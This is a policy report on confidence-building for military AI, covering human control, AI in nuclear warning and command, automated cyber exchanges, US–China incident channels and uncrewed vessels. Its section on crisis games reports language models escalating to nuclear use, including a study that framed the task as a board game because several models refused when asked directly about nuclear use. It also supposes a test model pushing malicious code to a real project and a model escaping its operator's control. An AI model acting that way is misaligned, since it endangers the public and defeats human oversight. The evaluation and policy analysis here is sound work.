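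A deeper tension between Sisson's model and the use-case method is that a use case describes events, while she built her model deductively to move discussion away from such descriptions and towards the concepts and values behind decisions. She thinks debate on the subject is either too technical for policymakers or too abstract to yield general principles. The two approaches can still help each other if analysts tell the story first and then check her list for causes they left out. Anyone who had told the story of the mast only as a malfunction would find four more explanations to consider.

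Kori's bilateral mechanism looks most useful for this kind of doubt. India and China already handle friction through flag meetings, where officers talk face to face at the border, and through higher-level talks between commanders. An officer at a flag meeting can say that a drone strayed, but may have no way to support the claim. The USI of India, a defence think tank in New Delhi, argues more generally that traditional tools for preventing risks and managing incidents may not be equipped for military AI. A standing group of engineers and lawyers might at least agree in advance on what evidence would distinguish a fault from an order. It would do little for a herder worried about facial images, or for a commander who suspects the testers cut corners.

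### What human control is supposed to achieve

Many doubts in a use case concern whether a person was really in charge, and states disagree about what that requires. In a message to the Geneva conference, the UN Secretary-General said that "humans must always retain control over decision-making functions". But Afina and Mannsperger also report arguments that existing humanitarian law contains no specific and precise obligation to involve a human, and that people can be a liability because human acts and decisions cause many violations of that law. Jovana Davidovic of the Peace Research Institute Oslo takes a position in between, arguing that the key is to preserve appropriate human intention, which need not mean that a person presses the final button.

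The choice of terms is partly political. Davidovic observes that recent policy documents have moved from "meaningful human control" towards "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The newer phrase may describe some operations better, but it may also be easier to accept for states that want to keep their flexibility.

Davidovic asks three questions about any rule that requires human involvement: why the rule requires it, what kind it requires, and when. A planner or procurement officer cannot apply a rule that doesn't specify all three.

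The possible reasons include safety, accountability, human dignity and the stability of institutions, and they lead to different requirements. On the border, an army that cares about accountability might only need a record of which officer approved each alert. If it cares about safety, that officer also needs a second source of information and enough time to consult it. A concern for dignity might rule out letting software alone label a person as a threat, however accurate it has been.

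Human involvement also takes different forms. Control means that a person can intervene or stop the system, and judgment means applying an understanding of the context to a particular decision. Deliberation means weighing the matter, a process that may have value in itself. Intent means that the results stay in line with what the commander wanted. The operator in the European Defence Agency's story loses control when the link fails. The results may still follow her intent if someone set the rules for a lost link beforehand, which the case study calls "human-before-the-loop".

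For the third question, Davidovic uses the targeting cycle, which runs from the commander's intent to the assessment after a strike. Surveillance needs a different sequence, which at the border might be the software raising an alert, the operator reporting it, and a patrol leaving the post. A government could truthfully say that a human approves every patrol even if nobody checks the alerts that prompt the patrols.

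Militaries distinguish between systems where a human is "in the loop" and must approve an action, "on the loop" and can step in while supervising, or "out of the loop", leaving the system to act alone. Sun warns of a related problem, that in many systems of the first two types the human often provides only formal approval or symbolic oversight and has little real chance to intervene. He therefore wants governments to be able to demonstrate human control, not just declare it.

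The alert log would provide one such demonstration. In the earlier example, about 100 of the month's 110 alerts were false. An operator who approved all 110 was not exercising much judgment, even if the manual required it, but one who rejected 90 may have been. The log would not prove this, because an operator could reject alerts at random, but it is better evidence of judgment than a job title.

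Sun would keep people in or on the loop for nuclear command and for identifying targets in lethal operations. He thinks certain surveillance and logistics systems could gradually come to work without constant human control, provided their decisions do not directly trigger lethal consequences. That condition can be hard to apply at the border, where an alert does not itself kill anybody but may send armed soldiers towards other armed soldiers. To decide how much human involvement the system needs, analysts have to look beyond the label "surveillance" to what happens after the alert.

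### Gathering the doubts

Analysts who fill in a table of doubts alone may list mostly their own. They can find out what other people think through interviews, scenario workshops and tabletop exercises.

Interviews are good for finding doubts that people will not voice in front of colleagues. The US auditors learned of the gaps in the Pentagon's monitoring by asking officials. But interviewees can report only what they have noticed, and serving officers may repeat the official position. Access is also uneven. A researcher in Delhi can probably find an Indian drone operator more easily than a Chinese one, and may end up with a detailed record of one side's distrust and guesses about the other's.

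In a scenario workshop, people from different professions discuss an imagined event. An engineer may learn that the commander never sees the error rate, which neither would have mentioned in an interview. UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) draws on five regional consultations. Four were held in person, each after a one-day forecasting exercise. The exercises gave participants an insight into key policy issues, which surely made the discussion better informed, but they may also have suggested what to worry about. Any scenario has this problem, because its author decides what goes wrong. A workshop about a misidentified herder will produce doubts about facial recognition and perhaps none about hacking. Senior participants can also silence junior ones, who often know the equipment better.

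In a tabletop exercise, people take on roles and decide what to do as events unfold, which can show whether they act on the doubts they profess. Exercises can also produce data for comparison. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) breaks down participants' priorities for assurance in a procurement exercise by capability and by region. These priorities may not represent those of the participants' governments or regions.

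Exercises mislead in other ways. The players' lives are not at risk, so they may be bolder than they would be at a real post. They also know the exercise is about AI, so they may suspect a software error much sooner than a soldier watching a real drone would. If Indian players take the Chinese roles, or the reverse, the result shows what the players' own side expects of the other, which is useful but should be recorded as their own side's distrust.

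For the border, it would make sense to interview people in each country separately first, then write the scenario from the doubts they raise. The scenario could include at least one event that no interviewee mentioned, so that it doesn't just confirm those doubts. An exercise could then test how people behave. If officers call the software reliable in interviews but send a scout to check every alert, their behaviour is probably the better guide to how much they trust it.

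## Use case: AI in nuclear warning and command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems warn of an attack, help leaders decide how to respond, and carry their orders to the nuclear forces. They have to ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off otherwise. These demands conflict because a government will want to make launching easier if it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack, but harder if it fears accidents.

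### Where AI could enter the chain

AI could be used at four points between sensor and launch, according to Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, a study from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. At the warning stage, machine learning could sort data from satellites, radar and sonar and pick out unusual activity, such as preparations to deploy nuclear weapons. In decision support, it could summarise the situation for leaders or recommend options. It could also help planners choose targets, taking account of weather and likely civilian casualties. Once a leader has decided, it could help the order reach the forces sooner.

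Automation in this field is older than modern AI. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", as semi-autonomous. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and its communications link to the leadership no longer worked, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Perimeter reportedly remains active.

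States acknowledge very little about what AI does in their NC3, but they say more about what it will not do. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). Russia also claims to be building Poseidon, an autonomous underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead.

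The rest comes mostly from outside analysts. Wehsener and colleagues concluded in 2023 that American decision support used AI to process and present information, not to make decisions, and that Russia used it mainly to analyse early-warning data. They thought China was likely to add AI to its warning systems because it has long feared failing to detect an attack. They found little about Britain or France, where the law allows documents on nuclear weapons to stay classified indefinitely. AsiaOne reported that Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute saw signs in February 2026 that both the United States and China were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

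### Why most alarms would be false

Nuclear attacks are far rarer than the incursions in the border example, so an even larger share of alarms is likely to be false. Suppose that one in every million events a warning system assesses is a real attack. The system detects 99.9 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. These figures are invented, and probably flatter any real system. The chance that a given alarm is real is then:

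(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

So about one alarm in a thousand is real. Even one real attack per million events is too high an estimate, because at 1,000 events a day it would mean a nuclear attack roughly every three years.

The result changes a good deal with the arrangement of the sensors and the state of the world:

| Case (all figures invented, per million events) | Real attacks detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
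|---|---|---|---|
| One system | about 1 | about 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two systems must agree, and their errors are unrelated | about 1 | about 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Two systems must agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | about 1 | about 500 | 1 in 500 |
| One system, in a crisis where one event in 1,000 is an attack | 999 | 999 | 1 in 2 |

The United States requires two systems to detect an attack independently, and the second row of the table shows why. The benefit depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If both used models trained on similar data, they might misread the same unusual cloud in the same way, and a government could lose most of the protection while still following its two-system rule.

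In the last row, the software is no better, but the alarm is more believable because an attack was more likely to begin with. In practice nobody knows that likelihood, so leaders have to rely on their own view of the rival's intentions. A government that already expects an attack will find the same alarm more convincing than one that does not.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by making a warning system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real attacks. Wehsener and colleagues report that Russian officers worry about both errors. But some scholars cited by Schwartz and Horowitz argue for using AI because more accurate and earlier warning would give leaders time to think. Participants in the IST study said that any AI in NC3 must lengthen the time available to check for false alarms and deception.

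### What officials and engineers distrusted

The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the IST study to clarify the risks of AI in NC3 and find CBMs that might reduce them. The researchers held interviews, roundtables and two workshops, then ran a tabletop exercise. Project participants included senior officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, along with AI researchers, particularly in AI safety.

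The players advised a national leader during a crisis involving four fictional countries. In the early rounds, they considered whether to add AI to their NC3 and how to respond when a rival did. In later rounds, a decision-support system drew on several combined data streams, and an enemy attacked that system. The last round added targeting.

The players had more confidence in human sources than in machine ones. Wehsener and colleagues do not say how large the gap was, and they recommend further research on it. Some players explained that officials have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm. Others replied that people may overrate intelligence from human sources. The players also complained that they lacked comprehensive accuracy statistics, so their caution may have been reasonable.

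Engineers questioned whether the imaginary systems were realistic, while officials tended to distrust whatever was hard to understand. The two groups also used "explainable" differently. To engineers, it meant that a technique could make a model's workings visible, while to officials it often meant that an expert could tell them how the model had reached its answer. During a real alert, an official who was told that a system was explainable might therefore expect an explanation that nobody could give.

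Distrust also depended on the task. The players mostly accepted an imaginary algorithm for limiting casualties, but one that analysed the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Some were willing to leave AI systems running in a crisis to measure their accuracy, without acting on the results. An adversary would have trouble telling a system being tested from one in use, which may be why some players suggested signalling to the adversary that the systems were still in development.

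Finally, the players feared that a rival in a hurry might skip software tests or fail to correct biases in its systems. All the officials the study lists were American, so these fears show only one side's distrust. A Chinese or Russian group might have had the same fears about the Pentagon.

### Four possible futures

The Institute for Security and Technology returned to the subject in April 2025 with a workshop in Washington for more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. The institute's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes the four scenarios they discussed, which differ in how far states have put AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and what rules they have agreed on.

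| Scenario | AI in NC3 | Rules | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Extensive, but only humans can order a launch | Nearly all nuclear-armed states sign a declaration | Leaders short of time rely too heavily on automated cues |
| AI Arms Race | Extensive, including target lists that update automatically | None | Errors and deception cause escalation before people can step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks such as logistics and maintenance | Shared limits and reporting | AI spreads into critical tasks without anyone noticing |
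| Asymmetric Instability | Limited in the US and China, extensive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Some states restrain themselves and others do not | A badly built system raises a false alarm |

The scenarios are useful prompts but not evidence about what is likely. Each comes with discussion questions, such as what guardrails would help, but no answers. In both of the stable worlds, states cooperate only after near misses, so the writers seem to doubt that governments would act without a scare. The fourth scenario shows an American point of view, since the United States is among the careful states and Russia among the reckless ones.

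Human-Controlled Stability is perhaps the most instructive scenario. Every government in it promises to keep AI out of critical functions, but each defines "critical" differently and keeps the details secret for national security reasons. AI may enter through intelligence filtering or cyber defence, where few people would think of it as part of a nuclear decision, so a government could break its promise without realising it.

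### Language models in crisis games

A language model with no authority to launch could still affect a nuclear decision by shaping the assessments and options that leaders see. Since 2024, researchers have tested this kind of influence by having models act as players or advisers in simulated crises.

In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, all run by the same model, that chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five models tested showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That study had no human players, but in *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts and three GPT models the same fictional crisis between the US and China. Humans and models did not differ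 significantly in how often they chose about half of the 21 possible actions, but the models could be more aggressive. The models also made no significant distinction between simulated players described as pacifists and those described as aggressive sociopaths, which is a poor sign for software meant to predict how a particular foreign leader will act.

These models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced their intentions, which they were free to ignore, and then moved simultaneously. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all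 of its games with a time limit.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation, which sometimes replaced a player's move with a more forceful one. Only that player learned that the change was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a lesser nuclear move. Its opponent could not have known that the escalation was an accident. Soldiers face the same difficulty, with much lower stakes, when a drone hits their camera mast.

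The game's rules help explain these results because they rewarded escalation. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the other details of each scenario.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, instead gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. They asked each version of a question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were more common, making up 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

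The models were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A human adviser who switched between such options without new information would soon be replaced. The answers also varied with the country being advised. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ too. They had no answers from human experts for comparison, and the fixed options left out steps such as asking for more information.

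Models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from the study designs. Payne's models had many turns in which they could use nuclear weapons and gained from outdoing an opponent, while those tested by Jensen and colleagues answered one question at a time with nothing to win. A defence ministry could honestly cite the low figure to show that its software was safe, and a rival could cite the high one to show that it was unsafe.

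The language in which a model is prompted or reasons can change its advice on nuclear use. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a further test with English prompts, an instruction to reason in Japanese instead of English cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent. Five other models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. The launch rates are therefore a poor guide to what the models would recommend in a real crisis, but they show that the result of a safety test in one language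 may not hold in another.

The main objection to these concerns comes from Elbaum and Panter (2025), who argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that careless use causes much of the escalation. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model from the French company Mistral. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is, cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

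This is good evidence that simple precautions can help, but it comes from one model in one game. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other aims. This matters because in Payne's open-ended games GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models, and a commander who saw such results might remove the calming instruction. Less randomness does not guarantee restraint either. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often. A rival government cannot see the instructions or settings, so even a successful fix would not reassure it.

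### Whose machine and whose promise

A government's doubts about its own AI systems are partly technical. It needs to know how often its warning software raises false alarms, whether two sensors share the same weaknesses, and whether a model gives the same advice when given the same input twice. It also relies on its testers to look for these faults. It can do most of this work without a rival's help.

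Doubts about a rival's warning system are harder to settle than doubts about one's own, because a government cannot test the other side's software. Even a government satisfied with its own system may fear that a false alarm in the other capital will lead to a missile attack. Each side therefore has an interest in the other's warning system working well. Players in the IST exercise saw the appeal of sharing test procedures, but worried that sharing too much would help an adversary improve its systems. The technical participants thought that states could agree on common standards without revealing sensitive methods. That seems possible for a test of whether two sensors make the same mistakes, since a government could describe the method and keep the results secret.

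The third source of distrust is doubt about a rival's promise that a human decides, which even flawless software would not remove. Schwartz and Horowitz found a reason a government might want to break such a promise. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a future Russian invasion of Estonia, with Russia threatening NATO countries that came to its aid. In some versions, an automated system would carry out a nuclear threat. All three experiments gave at least some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or more effective, because a machine would not hesitate as a leader might. The evidence was inconsistent, and survey answers may differ from decisions in a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz consider automation extremely dangerous and do not recommend it, but their results give a suspicious government some grounds for doubting a rival's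 assurances.

Even if a state keeps the promise, a president with six minutes, one screen and a summary written by a model may exercise little judgment in deciding, like a border operator who approves every alert.

### The Biden–Xi statement

In November 2024, Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle does not cover warning, decision support or targeting, where AI is more likely to be used. It also does not define human control, give either side a way to check compliance, or commit the other nuclear-armed states.

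Perimeter shows how much automation this wording allows. In the version Schwartz and Horowitz describe, an official in a bunker still had to make the final decision, so the system might well satisfy the principle. But a machine would already have determined that the country was under nuclear attack and that its leaders were probably dead.

The statement may still do some good without inspections. Automation can frighten a rival only if the rival knows about it, so a government that has endorsed human control would have to contradict itself in public to make the threat. The statement does much less to restrain a state that automates in secret.

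Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, a participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words for different levels of automation. He also proposes an explicit red line against letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons. A shared definition would be a clear improvement, especially if it covered the information that reaches the leader. For example, the two governments could declare that they will never treat an AI system's output alone as confirmation of an attack, or that they will each keep one warning channel free of machine learning. Neither could easily verify the other's compliance, but their engineers could at least discuss how such a channel would work. Wehsener and colleagues list related CBMs, including limits on AI in NC3, common testing standards, and a public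 acknowledgement that AI systems can fail.

### A pledge not to interfere with NC3

Other proposals would limit the use of AI to attack the warning and command systems themselves. Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. Both would still let an officer order such an attack and use AI to carry it out. A broader pledge would rule out any use of AI to interfere with the other side's NC3. Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals.

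The case for some pledge of this kind is strong. A state whose warning screens suddenly go blank may think a nuclear strike is about to begin, and Russian doctrine treats any attack on its NC3 as a possible justification for nuclear use. An attacker might also interfere more subtly, by poisoning the data an AI system depends on so that officers misjudge when to trust the system.

But the pledge would be hard to apply. States keep their intrusions secret, and a program planted to spy on a network may look much like one planted to disable it. NC3 may also share more sensors and networks with conventional forces in the future. The two governments would then have to agree on which systems the pledge protects, and neither will want to give the other a list of its most sensitive systems.

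Under the narrower version, both states promise that only humans can start such an attack, so the victim of a malfunctioning program has more reason to think that somebody ordered it. The broader version avoids this problem, but the victim may be unable to tell whether the intruder used AI. It would be easier to tell whether a state had broken a pledge against interfering with NC3 by any means, although that pledge would restrict both militaries more. With any of these pledges, a government would also need a way to explain an intrusion that it did not order, before the other side responds.

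## Use case: automated cyber operations

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or protect other computer systems. Armed forces can hand much of this work to AI, including the choice of how to respond to an intruder. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang each proposed how Washington and Beijing should address this in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Jiang fears that automated exchanges could escalate too quickly for anyone to step in. In this scenario, as AsiaOne summarised it, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before it understands what happened.

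### An exchange that nobody ordered

Whether this could happen depends largely on what the defensive AI is allowed to do. Much defensive software works only inside its owner's network, where it blocks connections or cuts off infected machines, and a foreign government would barely notice. The danger begins when the software is allowed to access a computer abroad to stop an intrusion at its source. The following invented exchange assumes that both countries allow this.

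| Minute | What happens | What Country A can see | What Country B can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A criminal gang hijacks a port's server in Country B and uses it to probe Country A's military supply network | Suspicious traffic from Country B | Probably nothing |
| 2 | Country A's defensive AI disables the server | A report that the software has stopped an intrusion | The port's cranes stop after a connection from Country A |
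| 5 | Country B's defensive AI disables the machines that the connection came from | Part of the supply network fails after a connection from Country B | A report that the software has answered an attack |
| 20 | Officers on both sides read the reports | Country B seems to have attacked twice | Country A seems to have attacked a civilian port |

Each country's software worked as its designers intended, and each government now has evidence that the other struck first. If the two systems had kept responding every three minutes, they would have responded four more times before any officer opened a report.

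Neither side can determine the other's intent from this evidence. A network address identifies the machine that made a connection but not who controlled it, and neither government knows that the gang exists. As with the drone at the border post, a deliberate act would have looked the same, and only the owner has the logs. If Country A shared the logs, Country B might suspect they were forged.

### How realistic the exchange is

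The exchange is a warning about what could happen, but it does not show that any armed force lets its defensive software strike back across a border. There is, however, official interest in giving AI a larger role in war. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, AsiaOne reported. He cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

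AI could also make an attacker's intent harder to judge by making attacks cheaper. Investigators could once treat a long, skilful intrusion as a sign that a well-funded state badly wanted something. If software can do similar work at little cost, investigators can infer much less from the skill involved about who was responsible or how much they wanted it.

A rival might also misread an accident during a test. Suppose a government laboratory tests an AI model with a live internet connection, and the model submits malicious code to a real software project. If the project belongs to a rival's defence ministry, the rival might trace the code to the laboratory and find it hard to believe that it was only a test.

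### Ordered, accidental or unauthorised

The victim of an attack wants to know above all whether somebody ordered it. Sisson notes that an autonomous system could also malfunction, exceed its instructions or be compromised. A malfunction gives the victim reason to distrust the technology. If the system exceeded its instructions, or an outsider took control of it, the victim may also distrust the people who were supposed to supervise and secure the system. If the government ordered the attack, better software and staff would not reduce the victim's distrust.

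An "unauthorised" operation used to mean one that an officer carried out without permission, and the government could punish the officer. With AI, it can also mean that the software took a step nobody had considered. The government cannot punish software, and if it says it has switched the software off, outsiders have trouble checking.

Suppose a program that a government planted for spying accidentally damages a network. The government would have to admit the spying to explain the damage, so it may stay silent even though it meant no harm. A government that did order an attack may call it an accident to delay retaliation, so the victim has to decide whether to believe any claim that the damage was accidental.

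A government's claim that an attack was an accident may be worth little without evidence. In a hypothetical set of 100 similar incidents, governments ordered 50 and the other 50 were accidents. The governments admit all 50 accidents, but they also claim that 40 of the attacks they ordered were accidents. Victims therefore hear 90 claims, 40 of them false. When a victim hears the claim, the chance that the government ordered the attack falls only from 50 to 44 per cent.

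Now suppose that some governments also hand over the technical details that the victim needs to remove the program. They might do so after 35 of the accidents but after only 5 of the ordered attacks, since sharing the details would ruin the operation. A victim who receives this help can put the chance of an ordered attack at 5 in 40, or 12.5 per cent. The help is convincing because a guilty government would rarely give it. But a rival may learn how the program works from the same details, so an innocent government will also hesitate to share them.

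### What Sisson and Jiang propose

Sisson would allow only humans to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command networks and strategically important infrastructure. Jiang also wants to protect infrastructure, but he names specific sectors, including energy, finance and healthcare. He proposes a dedicated military hotline as well, which the two governments would use after an AI incident had occurred.

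Naming sectors leaves less room for interpretation than the phrase "strategically important", which a government could read narrowly when it attacks and broadly when it is attacked. But a list can do harm if armed forces conclude that anything missing from it is a legitimate target.

Neither protection would necessarily have helped in the port exchange. Sisson's rule depends on who initiates an attack, and both governments could say in good faith that they had not initiated one, because their software only responded. A list of protected sectors would not have stopped Country A's software, because it had no way to detect that the server ran a port's cranes.

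To prevent the exchange, the two governments would need a broader rule requiring a person to approve any action outside a country's own networks, even a defensive one. Software could still defend those networks without waiting for approval. Armed forces might object that an intruder's AI would keep operating while they found an officer to approve a response. The officer might also approve whatever the software suggested, particularly at night with a network failing. Even so, under this rule neither strike in the example could have gone ahead without an officer's approval.

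Any such rule requires agreement on what counts as human control, which is why Jiang wants a shared definition. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue decided they needed parallel glossaries of AI terms to understand what the other side meant. Parallel glossaries can reveal where definitions differ, but the two sides would still have to agree on a shared one.

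Official statements leave similar gaps. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. His answer leaves unclear whether a program that defends a network counts as a weapon system.

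### How an incident channel would work

An incident channel is an agreed line through which one state tells another about an accident or unexplained act involving AI. With Jiang's hotline, a government could explain that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side treated it as deliberate. A workable procedure would have to cover every step from noticing the incident to explaining it afterwards.

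In the port exchange, an officer in Country A would first need to notice that the software had acted abroad. This is easy to miss in a report that also lists thousands of blocked connections, so the software should flag such actions separately. If a company runs the software, the company has to tell the government. The victim may notice first, so countries should be able to use the channel to ask about an incident as well as to admit one.

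Country A should send its first message before it knows everything that happened. The message might state that at 14.02 software protecting a military network disabled a server in Country B, and that no official ordered this. It might add that Country A has stopped the software from acting abroad and will write again within two hours. Country B can see whether the attacks stop, although it cannot check whether there was an order.

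Country B would then acknowledge the message and, ideally, suspend its own automated responses while it investigates. In the follow-up, each side would share its findings, help the other repair the damage, and correct any mistakes it had made in the first message.

Officials exchange messages much more slowly than the software responds. Two systems that respond every three minutes would produce 40 more responses in the two hours before Country A's promised second message. A channel can discourage leaders from adding to the exchange, but something else has to stop the systems, such as a limit on how often they may respond without a person's approval. The channel also has to run on equipment separate from the networks under attack. Both sides need a way to confirm who is writing, or a third party could send a false apology or threat.

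### What the United States and China agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as a notification system for incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal did not cover export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving out chips may have helped the proposal, because China argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers.

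Within a week, as Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the two governments announced that they had agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting planned for November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except in what they call AI. The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use this term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), refers only to AI.

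The difference could matter in an emergency. Many people use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human, so they would not apply it to a modest program guarding a supply network. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent described a plan for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two governments were still developing the channel, and that it would cover serious incidents involving each country's models. This wording could include a commercial model that escapes its operator's control, but whether it includes a specialised military program is less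 clear.

It is also unclear whether the channel is the military hotline that Jiang proposed. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs separately mentions that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) notes that the Chinese statement gave few details. An exchange between two military cyber systems could fall under either arrangement, or each office might assume the other was handling it.

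China's Foreign Ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while the United States divides AI security policy among several bodies, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, AsiaOne reported. The Treasury secretary has led the American work on the channel, so a message about a Pentagon program might have to pass through several offices before anyone sent it.

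### The record of US–China hotlines

Washington and Beijing already have a military crisis hotline, but its record is discouraging. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about it. China's defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The refusal was therefore a political choice that better equipment would not have changed.

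Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whose criticism AsiaOne reported, cites this episode to question the hotline's usefulness. She also blames a rigid hierarchy that discourages junior Chinese officers from taking the initiative. The two strikes in the port exchange took five minutes, but Freeman says nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

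One reply is that a government can benefit from sending a message even if nobody answers. The Washington–Moscow hotline began in 1963 as a teletype link for written messages. A written explanation from Country A could reassure Country B as long as somebody in authority read it. But an unanswered channel could do more harm than no channel, because a government that asks whether the other side launched an attack and hears nothing may take silence as an admission.

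Freeman's explanation of the delay also suggests a partial remedy. If Chinese officers cannot speak until their leaders have decided what to say, the leaders could approve a few standard messages in advance and let a duty officer send them. A message such as "we have received your report and are investigating" commits a government to very little. Beijing might not delegate even that much, and a rival might read a stock phrase as evasion, but it would still be better than several days of silence.

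Practice may also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Regular test messages would at least show whether somebody is on duty at both ends and how long an answer takes, though not whether Beijing would answer during a dispute like the one over the balloon.

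## Use case: uncrewed vehicles meeting at sea and in the air

A ship's crew that meets a foreign uncrewed vessel can watch how it moves but may not know who or what controls it. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board. A person steers a remotely piloted craft from a distance, while software steers an autonomous one for at least part of its journey, and the two can look identical from outside.

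### Four minutes on a frigate's bridge

Suppose a frigate from Country B is patrolling at night in waters that Country A also claims. A small uncrewed vessel five kilometres ahead turns towards it. The frigate is moving at 15 knots and the vessel at 25, so the gap closes at 40 knots, or about 1.2 kilometres a minute. The captain has roughly four minutes to decide what to do.

The crew can learn a fair amount in that time. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) lists what an observer can check about an uncrewed craft, including its position, speed, lights, markings and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it carries weapons. An observer cannot readily check whether the craft is autonomous, how it will respond to a threat, or how its owner would react to losing it. The crew may not even know who owns it, because several countries may have bought the same model. Some navies also hire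 companies to run uncrewed vessels, as the US Navy has done in the Persian Gulf.

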